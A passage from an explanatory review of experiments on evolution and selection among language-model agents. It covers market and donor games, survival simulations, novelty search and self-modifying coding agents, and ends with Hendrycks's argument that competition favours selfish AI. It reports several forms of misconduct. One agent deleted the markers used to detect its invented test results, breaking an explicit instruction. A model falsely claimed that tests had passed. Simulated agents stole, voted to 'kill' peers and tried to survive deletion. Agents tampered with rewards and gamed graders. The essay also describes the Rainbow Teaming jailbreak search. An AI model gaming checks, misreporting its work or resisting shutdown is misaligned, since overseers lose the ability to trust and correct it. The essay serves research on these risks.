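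The result resembles gaming the measure, since the token market fully rewarded answers that were nearly always wrong. The agents never interacted, so it isn't evidence about aggression or deception. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one task, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that written reasoning improves performance on it. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of evolution can happen, but not how often it would.

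A customer who checked the answers would presumably have stopped paying for them. As a next step, Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market that charges for both tokens and errors. The correlation is imperfect, so some agents get more right than others of the same length, and such a market might favour them.

### The donor game

In an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection over generations to agents that knew the rules and could plan. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much to give up. The other received twice that amount. The agents swapped roles each round and never met the same partner twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. However, a donor could see what the recipient had given in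 the previous round, and what the recipient's own partner had given before that, up to three steps back. Giving could therefore benefit a donor only if other agents rewarded a good reputation.

The six richest agents survived each game. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies, so strategies could pass from one generation to the next. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

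With GPT-4o, average wealth fell over the generations in all five runs. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and cooperation rose in several runs before crashing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose agents clearly grew wealthier on average, but they failed to build cooperation in two of the five runs. In those two runs, the first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of its resources, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails if initial generosity is below some threshold, though five runs are limited evidence for this.

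Final wealth also exaggerates differences in generosity. If every donor gives everything, average wealth is 15 after the first round and doubles in each of the remaining 11, reaching 30,720. If every donor gives half, the average ends at about 394. Raising the share to 60 per cent more than doubles this, to about 931.

Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control in which survivors were picked at random. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the best Claude run, and often less generous in the best GPT-4o run. Donations might therefore have risen in the first run and fallen in the second even without selection, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a bias. There was also some sign of selection, since more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run.

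*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the game because its fixed end means that cooperation is not an equilibrium. An agent gains nothing by donating in its last turn as donor. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be, so the agents could not reason backwards from the end. But an agent that happened to give less in the late rounds would still finish richer and be more likely to survive, even if it didn't know the end was near.

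In a second version, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters, and their average wealth fell sharply. Claude agents did it in 0.06 per cent and ended up richer than they did without the option. Both models had the same option and the same survival rule, so the difference came from the models.

All three models date from 2024, and later tests have used other games.

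### Contests between strategies written in advance

Language models often play repeated games poorly when they choose one move at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, therefore asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then turned these strategies into computer programs. The researchers requested 25 strategies for each of three attitudes, labelled aggressive, cooperative and neutral. An aggressive strategy typically began by defecting. It could exploit an opponent but not disable one, so this aggression is milder than the kind defined earlier.

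In each round, two players that both cooperated got 3 points each, and two that both defected got 1 each. A player that defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. Twelve players all played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, and each player drew a new strategy with its attitude for every match. One player, chosen with a probability proportional to its total points, was then copied, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. The copy inherited only the attitude. This continued until every player had the same attitude.

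This copying is exact, so it introduces no bias, and the result expected without selection can be calculated instead of measured with a neutral control. If parents were chosen at random, each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its starting share of the population, so four aggressive players out of 12 would win a third of the runs. Willis and colleagues did 100 runs for each setting. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the contest with four newer models and 500 runs per setting. Both studies used three styles of prompt and also tested versions with errors, in which a tenth of all moves were the opposite of what the strategy had chosen. The table gives the range across models and prompt styles.

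| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers if parents were random | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third aggressive | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| One third aggressive, with errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, with errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in nearly every case. The exception was ChatGPT-4o with the simplest prompt, whose aggressive players took over in 66 per cent of runs when they began with two thirds of the population. The average points per round explain why:

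| Points to | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, an aggressive player averages (7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26)/11 = 1.94. A cooperative player averages (8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99)/11, which is also 1.94. Selection therefore barely favours either type, and the result is close to chance. With four players of each type, aggressive players average 2.08 and cooperative players 2.47, and aggressive players took over in only 14 per cent of runs. The success of aggression depends on how common it is, as in the Hawk-Dove game, but here aggression does better when it is common, because cooperative players then have few others to cooperate with.

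The aggressive strategies still beat the cooperative ones head to head, by 2.09 points to 1.55. They lost the evolutionary contest because copying depended on a player's total points, not on whether it beat its opponent. Copying the winner of each match would have selected for aggression among the same strategies.

When the types began in equal numbers, errors made aggressive players take over more often in all 12 of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations of model and prompt. With errors, aggressive players took over in an average of 29 per cent of runs that began with equal numbers and 65 per cent of those that began mostly aggressive. These figures are close to the 33 and 67 per cent expected if parents were chosen at random. Errors therefore seem mainly to have weakened selection against aggression, although Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that noise shifts the outcome towards it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was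 the main exception. With two of the prompts, its aggressive players took over in 73 and 77 per cent of the runs that had errors and began mostly aggressive, more than chance would explain.

Both studies also asked the models to criticise and rewrite their own strategies. Rewriting made aggressive strategies more effective, largely because they cooperated more. In mostly aggressive populations without errors, rewriting raised the rate of aggressive takeovers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 59 per cent. Some of the "aggressive" populations in these results were therefore fairly peaceful. Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 points against each other, much closer to the score for full cooperation than to the score for constant defection.

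### When users copy what works

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can retaliate against the one opponent that exploited it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups in which players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of three models. Each user had told the assistant either to be selfish or to be collective, that is, to put the group's welfare first. As before, the models had written the strategies in advance.

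After each generation, every user compared results with a random other user and sometimes adopted that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was

1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the other user's payoff minus one's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a user with the worst possible result copies one with the best possible result 73 per cent of the time. This is fairly weak selection, but it had 2,000 generations to work. The inherited traits were the choice of model and the attitude, and both occasionally mutated at random. Without selection, half the users should have been collective on average.

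Willis and colleagues did 100 runs for each of three games and two group sizes. Welfare in the table runs from 0, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
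| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish assistants dominated all three games when the groups were large. The shared-fund game doubles every contribution of 1 and divides it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, who do well together, while a group of 64 is almost never entirely collective. Selection between groups, which made Muir's hens gentler, depends on such differences, so it could work only in the small groups.

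This may also explain why aggression did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma contests while selfishness did well here. Both 2026 studies included newer models, among them the small model GPT-5.4 Mini. It was among the most cooperative models in Zúñiga Bolívar's contest, but in groups of 64, its selfish version spread to 65 per cent of users in the shared fund and 80 per cent in the disaster game. A tit-for-tat player can punish a single cheater, but a member of a large anonymous group can only stop contributing, which hurts everyone.

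The simulated users considered only payoffs, had no brand loyalty and could switch freely. Their assistants couldn't communicate or build reputations. Willis and colleagues present the results as a guide to risks rather than a forecast. The outcome depended on the strength of selection, although larger groups remained riskier.

### Survival pressure without inheritance

In some widely reported simulations, language-model agents must struggle to survive but pass little or nothing on to a next generation. These simulations can show how a model reacts to danger and scarcity, but not how evolution would change it.

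Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid. The title refers to an old finding in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died if it had none left. Agents could gather food, move, rest, train, trade or attack. In the main experiment, Pasichnyk raised this amount of food from 2 to 7 units and recorded what the agents did.

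| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Trade peaked at a food cost of 5, which Pasichnyk interprets as a sign that moderate pressure is optimal. The peak rests on a single run, and there were few trades at a cost of 7 partly because the agents died quickly. Attempts to trade made up 9.5 per cent of all actions at a cost of 7, a larger share than at any other cost. Early deaths also make the fall in the number of attacks misleading. Agents attacked in about 12 per cent of their actions in the first run at a cost of 2 and in about 9 per cent at a cost of 7, so living agents attacked only slightly less often under harsher conditions.

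Pasichnyk then ran one game in which agents could reproduce. Eight "providers" could propose, and eight "choosers" could accept or refuse. No agent attacked, whereas attacks had made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions under survival pressure. The run included several hundred actions, so chance is unlikely to explain this. The food cost was 2, the same as in the two runs with the most attacks, so the reproductive game was not simply a gentler version of the survival game. But it also used a smaller grid, a newer version of the software and a new option to send messages, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

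The absence of attacks was due to how Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved when it had a reason in the game to court other agents, not to evolution. Only three offspring were born in 40 turns, and they inherited a mixture of their parents' physical attributes, such as strength and speed, but not their strategies. The same language model made every decision for parents and offspring. Pasichnyk made 22 runs across all phases, and most were the only run with their settings.

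*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation with even less inheritance. Its agents live in a virtual town with more than 40 locations, where they can talk, vote, write code, and hug or punch one another. An agent that fails to maintain its energy and resources gradually loses the ability to act. Each agent keeps its own diary and memories. Residents can vote to create a new agent or delete an existing one, but nothing in the platform's design makes new agents resemble successful ones, so deaths can filter the population without making it evolve.

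Akkil and colleagues all work for Emergence AI, the enterprise AI startup (Fortune, 2026) that built the platform, so they are reporting on their own company's product. They say they are releasing the prompts, settings and logs, which would let outsiders check the results.

In May 2026, the company reported on five worlds that had run in parallel for up to 15 days, one for each of four models and one with a mixture. IFLScience quotes its crime counts:

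| World | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | Stable for the full 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Everyone dead in about four days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | Everyone dead within a week |
| Mixed | 352 | Crime levelled off after seven agents died |

Gemini's world had far more crimes in total than Grok's, but both had about 46 per day. GPT-5 Mini's agents were hardly aggressive but, according to Gizmodo, failed to do what they needed to survive. Claude's agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they did commit some in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it.

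Each model had only one world, so nobody can tell how much of this was chance. In the donor game, five populations of Claude agents started from identical instructions and reached very different outcomes. The agents in Emergence World also responded to live news, weather and internet searches, which makes it harder to trace the cause of any particular event.

A second edition followed in September, with seven worlds over 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the company staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents believed false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, and looked for ways to survive deletion when they thought humans might end the experiment. The report mentions no matching worlds without these shocks, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour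 the shocks caused. According to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news article about the September edition, the world with only Grok agents again ended on the fourth day, because the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This makes it more likely that the May result was due to the model, although two worlds are very few.

### Does the model or the selection rule matter more?

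The market and the donor game appear to give opposite answers because each experiment varied only one factor. The market experiment used the same model throughout, and accuracy was 94 or 10 per cent depending on the payment rule. Cooperation in the donor game rose or fell depending on the model, while the rule stayed the same. Neither experiment could therefore show how much the factor it held constant matters.

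Zúñiga Bolívar varied more things at once and calls the company that made the model the strongest correlate of the outcome, but his figures make this doubtful. In mostly aggressive populations without errors, the largest difference in the rate of aggressive takeovers between models given the same prompt style was 24 to 34 percentage points, depending on the style. The largest difference between prompt styles for the same model was 24 to 47 points, depending on the model. The two Google models also differed from each other. Each company's model had turned its own strategies into code, so some of the differences between companies may reflect programming skill. He did 500 runs per setting, but all of them drew on one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, so the runs do not show how much a second set would have differed.

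The 2026 experiment by Willis and colleagues is better evidence that the rules matter. Every run had the same three models and two attitudes available, but increasing the group size from 4 to 64 cut the share of collective users in all three games. The models also mattered, because they determined which selfish strategies could spread. Selfish versions of GPT-5.4 Mini took over most of the disaster game, while selfish versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common type in the harvesting game.

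In the donor game, a single model, either Claude or GPT-4o, wrote the first strategies, chose the donations and wrote the new strategies in each generation. A difference between Claude and GPT-4o could therefore come from their starting dispositions, from how their strategies performed under selection, or from bias in how they copied strategies. Vallinder and Hughes suggest measuring this bias by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Using one model to write the new strategies and another to play the game would separate the roles further.

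## Does open-ended search make harmful strategies more or less likely?

In most of the experiments so far, an agent left more copies if it earned more points, money or votes. Open-ended search loosens this rule. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, treats a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and learnable. Such a system may have no final goal, or it may use a score as one of several reasons to keep a variant.

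### How open-ended methods choose what to keep

Novelty search ignores the score altogether. The researcher first chooses a way to describe behaviour in numbers, such as the place where a robot ends up in a maze. In the version that Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, describes, the algorithm then compares each variant with the k most similar behaviours in the population and in an archive of past variants. Its novelty is the average distance to them:

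novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k

Suppose four simulated robots finish 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres from the start, and k is 2. The robot at 10 metres has a novelty of (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, while the one at 2 metres has a novelty of 1. If a second robot reaches 10 metres, the novelty of both is (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, and if a third does, the novelty of all three is zero. A behaviour therefore gains copies while it is rare and loses its advantage as it spreads.

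Quality-diversity methods use the score again, but only to compare similar variants. MAP-Elites, a well-known example, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the highest-scoring variant in each cell. A slow walker then competes with other slow walkers, not with runners. A related method, novelty search with local competition, compares each variant with its nearest neighbours instead of using a fixed grid.

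A third group of methods changes the tasks. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It adds courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, giving priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.

### Less reason to cheat, but more ways to find

Price's equation suggests that these methods should reduce cheating. If the score has no effect on who reproduces, a trick that raises the score is not copied more often, so it should not take over the population as the exploits did in the runs Oved and colleagues examined.

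An exploit is often a new behaviour, so novelty search rewards it. A walker that breaks the physics engine and flies across the arena would get a very high novelty score. Novelty search may also find exploits that a search optimising only for performance would miss, because it keeps exploring after it finds a good solution. Quality-diversity methods keep the best variant of each kind of behaviour, so if cheating is possible within every kind, every variant they keep may be a cheat.

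Creative search also makes exploits harder to anticipate. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one AlphaEvolve user described a program that created a new type of list and redefined its length. A critique agent caught many common exploits before the search began, but new ones still emerged. AlphaEvolve selects for a score, so this is evidence about inventive mutation, not selection for novelty.

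### A direct comparison

Nilsen tested both sides of this argument on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that calculates its reward. He evolved small neural networks in two grid worlds that DeepMind designed for safety research. Each world also had a hidden safety score, which counted only what an agent achieved without tampering.

At each time step in the first world, an agent earned a point if a diamond was in the goal area and lost a point for each rock there. Two switches reversed these values. An honest agent could score at most 93 by pushing the diamond into the goal, but an agent that flipped the rock switch and pushed everything in could approach 300. In the second world, an agent earned points for tomato plants that looked watered. Good honest agents walked around watering the plants and earned about 15 points, while an agent could earn about 54 by standing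 on a square that made every plant look watered.

Nilsen ran a conventional score-based algorithm called NEAT, novelty search and both quality-diversity methods ten times each per world, with a million evaluations per run. He gave the diversity methods two descriptions of behaviour. The tailored one recorded where the diamond and rocks ended up or, in the tomato world, how many plants the agent had watered and squares it had visited. The general one recorded only the agent's moves.

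| Method | Description of behaviour | Honest solution in the diamond world | Honest watering in the tomato world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | None | Not kept in any run | Very little |
| Novelty search | Tailored | Found in every run, but not always kept | Some |
| Novelty search | General | Not kept | Little |
| Quality-diversity | Tailored | Kept in every run | Sometimes close to human performance |
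| Quality-diversity | General | Kept in many runs | Little |

Diversity helped honest solutions survive, but it did not stop the cheating. In the diamond world, average scores rose and average safety scores fell throughout the runs of both quality-diversity methods, because a growing share of the population was tampering. In the tomato world with the general description, novelty search with local competition produced only agents that tampered in all ten runs, although they took different routes to the same square.

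The benefit therefore depends on whether the description distinguishes honest behaviour from cheating. In the tomato world, the tailored description counted watered plants, so it already contained much of what the researcher wanted. Nilsen concedes that it may be unrealistically specific. In the diamond world, the honest solution probably survived because no cheat could improve on its final arrangement of objects. With the diamond in the goal and the rocks outside it, flipping the rock switch earns nothing.

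Even when the search keeps honest agents, the highest-scoring agent in the final population is still a cheat in both worlds. The honest agents are useful only to someone who can recognise cheating and is willing to choose a lower-scoring agent. Both worlds are also very small, and nobody could be deceived or attacked in them. This is therefore a direct comparison of novelty and score selection for one kind of harm, but it provides little evidence about other kinds.

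### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also keep producing new behaviour without any reward for novelty, because each side's improvement gives the other side a new problem. In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2019), teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite reward. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

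The seekers first learned to chase, and the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders began to lock the ramps before the seekers could move. Eventually, seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter. This "surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes.

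The agents found other flaws in the physics engine. Some hiders pushed ramps through the outer wall and out of the arena, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp against a wall at a certain angle. These tricks exploited flaws in the simulation more than flaws in the scoring, since a surfing seeker did find the hiders. They would still be a serious problem for a designer who planned to use the behaviour in real robots.

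The experiment used reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, rather than evolution. It shows that competition can produce a long series of strategies that the designers did not plan, but not whether a reward for novelty would have led to more exploits or fewer. Baker and colleagues did compare competition with rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, but only to see which taught more useful skills, and they found that competition did.

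### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Later open-ended systems modify the code of language-model agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents rewrite themselves. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding problems instead.

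A run begins with one simple agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on ten problems, and on more if it does well enough. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

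An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. As a simplified example, suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 20 per cent of problems and has no children (20 / 1 = 20) is then four times as likely to be the next parent as one that solves 50 per cent and has nine children (50 / 10 = 5).

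This weakens the selection pressure on the score but doesn't remove it. The number of children is also only a rough measure of novelty, since an agent with no children can still behave like all the others. When the run ends, the researchers choose the agent with the highest score.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 problems from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents wrote themselves better editing tools, made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose between the results. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. A version of the search that always modified the latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent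 made all the changes.

The gains were mostly real improvements in coding. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot problems, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent, even though it had not been selected on Polyglot. Its design also worked with a newer language model. But selection seems to have exaggerated the result of the Polyglot run. The winner of that run solved 38 per cent of the 50 problems used to select it but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the original agent's score hardly changed. Picking the best of many agents on so few problems partly rewards luck or a chance fit with those problems.

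### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the agents. When its input became very long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote that a test had passed when it had not run the test. A user who trusted such a report could end up with broken software.

To detect these false reports, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding this and could reach 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers.

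The run lasted 150 rounds and produced two notable agents. One scored 1.67 by improving how it recorded tool use and removing invented results from its text. The other got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers. This did not solve the problem, because with no markers to imitate, the model could invent a tool's output without setting off the check.

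This meets the definition of functional deception, because the agent succeeded by misleading the check. It is harder to say whether anything intended to deceive. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, which a programmer might make for ordinary reasons. But the edit broke an explicit instruction and raised the agent's score.

A language model wrote the cheat within two steps, too quickly for it to be a product of long selection, and the cheat then ranked highest by score. The run had no neutral control, so we can't tell how often the model would have made the same edit without selection. Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the measure more often when they could see the checking code, which fits the earlier evidence that access to the scorer matters.

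The archive had the same effect here as in Nilsen's grid worlds. It preserved both an agent that had made real progress and one that had cheated, but the cheating agent scored higher. The researchers could tell the two apart because they had a record of every change.

In all these experiments, the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They could modify their own code, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The isolation protected the outside world but could not make the score more accurate. The researchers monitored the changes and did not use the agents in real software projects. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour, although the system accepted or rejected each modification without human approval.

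### What the successors report

Most of the successors change how the search chooses or combines agents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) lists three. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a parent by its own performance and that of all its descendants. Group-Evolving Agents combines improvements from different branches of the family tree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that evolves with the coding agent and gives it extra feedback. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also discusses Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

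Judging agents by their descendants' scores could discourage some exploits and favor others. A shortcut that raises an agent's own score without improving its descendants would earn it less credit, but an exploit that every descendant inherits would earn it more, because it would raise all their scores.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further by allowing agents to rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. In the original system, the researchers had written the instructions for proposing changes, which suited only coding. The new version did about as well at coding and also learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to design rewards for a simulated robot. The experiments took place in isolated environments under human oversight. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how agents were evaluated or how parents were selected,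 although the researchers made a preliminary attempt to let them improve parent selection.

Those limits matter because an editable improvement procedure creates a new kind of risk. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a revision could weaken the safety checks that later changes must pass, making further bad changes more likely. Lin and colleagues add that safety features often slow an agent down or make it refuse more tasks, so selection for performance would tend to remove them. This argument is plausible but isn't based on measurements.

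The few measurements from related systems are mixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selected self-modifying agents by a numerical grade, then tested three of them on kernel programming, which had not been used in the selection. The original agent gamed the measure in 55 per cent of 38 cases, a descendant in 39 per cent and a later descendant in 32 per cent. A human-designed version did so in 39 per cent.

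So selection for a score does not always make agents cheat more on other tasks. The evidence is limited because it comes from one lineage of agents, and the last drop, from 39 to 32 per cent, amounts to only three cases. The study could not identify which changes were responsible for the decline, but the way the system accepts changes may help explain it. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE², which appears to be the same system, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Agents that had learned to exploit visible feedback would gain little from doing so in that evaluation.

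*Harmony Harness* (2026) shows how a weaker test can fail. It evolved the software around a coding agent to make the agent write working code that resisted attacks. In one version of the experiment, the model proposing changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the system accepted any change that did not reduce the share of working programs. The winning software passed on both function and security for all 30 problems used in the search, while the original passed on both for 46.7 per cent. The study classes this as reward hacking and concludes that a safety score from the problems used in the search is not evidence of safety. Adding safety to the score therefore isn't enough if the search can exploit the grader.

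### Creativity against control

Researchers working on open-ended AI began discussing its safety before such systems existed. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that the main question is whether anyone can control a creative system productively and predictably. If its designers could foresee everything it would produce, it would hardly be open-ended. The three researchers propose studying the problem in artificial life, a field that has long dealt with unexpected results from evolution.

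Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic about open-endedness, which they consider essential for superhuman AI. They still describe its risks as notable and argue that safety must be studied alongside open-endedness, because the right solution may depend on how a system works. They consider solving these problems a minimum requirement, since people could not make good use of an open-ended system they could not understand or direct.

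*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), by Sheth and colleagues, argues that a constraint that works early on may stop working as an open-ended system changes, so people would have to keep updating their guidance. It also argues that alignment is a different problem for such systems, because the usual approach assumes that designers have specified an objective, whereas an open-ended system's goals can change during its lifetime.

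These positions are compatible, since Hughes and colleagues mainly discuss how to do the research and Sheth and colleagues discuss when to release the results. The hide-and-seek and AlphaEvolve experiments both confirm the concern that creative systems find exploits nobody expected, but the Darwin Gödel Machine is weak evidence for the claim about changing goals. Its designers specified the objective and kept it fixed, and the agent that deleted the markers was pursuing a high score in a familiar way. A system that invented its own tasks and standards would test the claim better.

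### Using diversity to find failures

A search that rewards unusual exploits can also be useful for safety, because testers want to find them. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. Each cell of the grid combined a type of harm, such as fraud, with a style of attack, such as role play. One language model rewrote the prompts, and another judged whether each new version worked better than the prompt already in its cell.

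A search for the single most effective prompt might return hundreds of versions of the same trick, and developers who trained the model to resist it could wrongly believe the model was safe. The grid forces the search to try other types of harm and attack. Samvelyan and colleagues reported that over 90 per cent of the resulting attacks succeeded against each model they tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Training a model on the attacks made it safer without reducing its general performance.

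Those models are old, so the success rate is weak evidence about current ones. The method also shares a weakness with Nilsen's algorithms. It spreads its search only across the differences that the grid describes, so it may miss a type of failure that nobody thought to include. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the search will fill the grid with prompts that fool the judge without making the model produce harmful answers.

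### The missing experiment

No study appears to have compared deception or aggression under selection for novelty and selection for a score. Nilsen's comparison covers only reward tampering by small networks. Zhang and colleagues came close by running the Darwin Gödel Machine with and without the archive, but they compared the two versions on coding performance, not on how often agents cheated.

A suitable experiment would start four populations from the same language-model agent and select parents differently in each: by score, by novelty, by a quality-diversity method, and at random as a neutral control. All four would use the same model to rewrite agents and the same number of evaluations. If the rewriting models differed, their biases could explain a difference in harm. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly keeps the editor and its procedure fixed to isolate changes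 in the program that the system selects.

The tasks would need known loopholes and a hidden measure of honest success. To test deception, some tasks could let an agent win by making false reports that a hidden record would expose. To test aggression, others could let an agent disable a rival program, with a penalty the researchers could vary. Each group would need many runs, since a single lucky mutation can shape a whole archive.

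The researchers should report the share of agents that cause harm and the number of different ways they do it, because novelty search might reduce the share of harmful agents but increase the variety of harm. They should also report how often the agent a user would pick is harmful, as the top scorers were in Nilsen's worlds.

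## Will competition between AI systems in the world select for selfish ones?

In the experiments described so far, researchers either chose which variants to copy or wrote the rules of the world where copying happened. Nobody does either for AI systems in general use. Companies build new models on the ones that sold, customers switch to whatever works better, and hobbyists modify models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are free to download. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that this competition is a form of natural selection and will favour AI systems that act against human interests. Philosophers and biologists have disputed the argument since.

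### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) first argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects variation because armies, companies and individuals want different things from their AI systems. Heredity is easy to satisfy because developers adapt earlier models and imitate successful rivals. Even when companies train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more than others.

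His next premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, which he defines by behaviour, not intent. A selfish trait helps its carrier spread, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long.

Hendrycks thinks AI agents will face similar pressures. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of an agent told never to break it, and some extra ones, so it should generally do better. A company is also less likely to switch off an agent that it has built into its daily operations than one it can easily do without. The example about the law assumes that the agent is good at judging when it will get caught, and that customers won't pay more for an agent that reliably obeys the law.

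Earlier sections described ways selection can favour cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts they will help. Under Hamilton's rule, an AI system could come to help its own copies, but this would not extend to people. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer or withhold, and he expects AI systems to eventually outperform people at almost everything.

Finally, he argues that competition weakens human correction of AI systems. A company that checks its AI system's work for months without finding a mistake will be tempted to drop the checks to save money, and rivals that keep checking will fall behind. If AI systems then design their successors, people also lose influence over the next generation.

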